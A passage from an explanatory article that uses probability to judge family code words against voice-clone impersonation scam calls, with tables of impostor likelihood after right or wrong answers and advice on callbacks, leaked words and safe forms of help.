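p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Nobody knows the true rates, but suppose that 20 of 100 urgent calls are fake and that all 20 impostors get the word wrong. If 40% of real relatives forget the word, roughly the share of people who forgot their random codes after about two weeks without using them, 32 of the 80 real callers also get it wrong. If Ruth hung up on all 52 callers who gave a wrong answer, only 20 of them, or 38%, would be impostors.

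If rehearsal reduces forgetting to 5%, only four real callers fail, and 20 of the 24 wrong answers (83%) come from impostors. Rehearsal doesn't catch more impostors, since all 20 fail in both cases, but 28 fewer real relatives come under suspicion. A wrong answer therefore changes from weak evidence of an impostor to fairly strong evidence.

The result also depends on how common fake calls are:

| Share of urgent calls that are fake | Chance of a fake after a wrong answer, if 40% of real relatives forget | The same, if 5% forget |
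|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 51% |
| 20% | 38% | 83% |
| 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 80% | 91% | 99% |

If a fifth of urgent calls are fake, the bank's advice would be right 99% of the time only if no more than about one in 400 real relatives failed to give the code word. No experiment on rarely used secrets gives reason to expect so few failures, especially from people who have just been in an accident.

Stress weakens the evidence further. Suppose it halves Daniel's odds of remembering, another invented figure. A failure rate of 5% then rises to 9.5%, and the chance that a wrong answer indicates a fake drops from 83% to 72%. A failure rate of 40% rises to 57%, and the chance of a fake drops from 38% to 30%.

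### What a right answer proves

Forgetting does much less damage to a right answer. As before, an impostor has a 1 in 676 chance of guessing a single random word. A leak is far more dangerous. These figures again assume that a fifth of urgent calls are fake:

| Share of impostors who can give the word | Chance of a fake after a right answer, if 40% of real relatives forget | The same, if 5% forget |
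|---|---|---|
| 1 in 676, by guessing | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 11% | 7% |
| All | 29% | 21% |

As long as the word is secret, a right answer almost proves that the caller is genuine, even in a forgetful family. If one impostor in 20 has learned the word, a caller who gives it is still very probably genuine. But if every impostor knows it, a right answer slightly raises the chance that the caller is an impostor, because real relatives sometimes forget the word, while impostors who have just read it in somebody's messages do not.

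Ruth can't tell which row applies to her, because she knows whether Daniel remembered the word last summer but not whether a criminal has read it in an old message. A family that has ever typed its word should therefore replace it, and if a caller asks for a large sum, Ruth should ring back even after a right answer.

### Why a wrong answer should lead to a callback

After a wrong answer, listening harder to the voice would help Ruth little. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners were only 1.2 times as likely to accept a voice as the real person's when it was real as when it was a clone. If Ruth concludes that the voice is Daniel's, the chance of a fake falls only from 38% to 34%, or from 83% to 81%, and even that assumes she hadn't already taken the voice into account.

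The caller's excuse for forgetting the code word is no better as evidence, for the same reason that a help desk learns little from a claim to have forgotten a password. If impostors prepare their stories and relatives in real trouble don't, a smooth, convincing excuse could even count slightly against the caller.

Ruth therefore needs new evidence from outside the call. ConsumerAffairs (2026) similarly advises people to verify the claim itself instead of trying to tell whether the voice is fake.

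The rule that a wrong answer means "I'll call you back" suits both families in the calculation. In the forgetful family, 62% of wrong answers come from a real relative and 38% from an impostor, so sending money after every wrong answer would often pay an impostor, and hanging up for good would usually abandon a relative. In the family that rehearses, one wrong answer in six still comes from a real relative. A callback takes a few minutes in either case.

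Ruth can also apply the rule to her neighbour and her old colleague, with whom she has no word to ask for.

### When nobody can call the real person back

Some genuine callers can't be called back because they have no phone. In focus groups held by LaRubbio and colleagues, several people said that contacting relatives wouldn't help if they couldn't reach them immediately.

Suppose, as in the earlier callback example, that Daniel answers 70% of his mother's calls when he is safe, and that every real emergency caller has lost his phone. In the forgetful family, callbacks expose 14 of the 20 impostors who gave a wrong answer. Callbacks go unanswered for the other six impostors and all 32 real relatives, so the chance that one of these callers is an impostor is 16%. In the family that rehearses, six impostors and four real relatives remain, so the chance is 60%. Neither figure justifies sending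 £2,000 or dismissing the possibility that Daniel needs help.

She should write down the caller's number before she hangs up, because it may be the only way to reach her son again. Better still, someone else can make the checks while she keeps the caller talking. That is roughly what happened in the Benz case, where the brother found the boy while the mother dealt with the man on the phone.

If the caller says he is in a hospital or a police station, Ruth can look up its number and call there. Hospital staff may refuse to say whether Daniel is a patient, but they can usually take him a message. If he then speaks to her on a call she made to the hospital's published number, she has completed a callback without using his phone. She can also pay the hospital directly, which an impostor will resist even though a real patient should welcome it.

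The hardest case is a caller no institution can vouch for, such as a man who says he was robbed and is calling from a stranger's phone. Ruth can still use the earlier test of three questions about shared memories, which Daniel would pass 85% of the time and a well-informed impostor 5%. If the caller passes, the chance that he is an impostor falls to about 1% in the forgetful family and 8% in the one that rehearses. An impostor who could relay her questions or had read Daniel's messages would pass far more often than 5% of the time.

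She can allow for that by choosing help that would be of little use to a criminal on another continent. A room booked in Daniel's name at a hotel whose number she has looked up, or a train ticket that only he can use, would get him through the night. If the caller refuses any help except an immediate transfer, Ruth should wait until she has heard from Daniel or from someone who has seen him.
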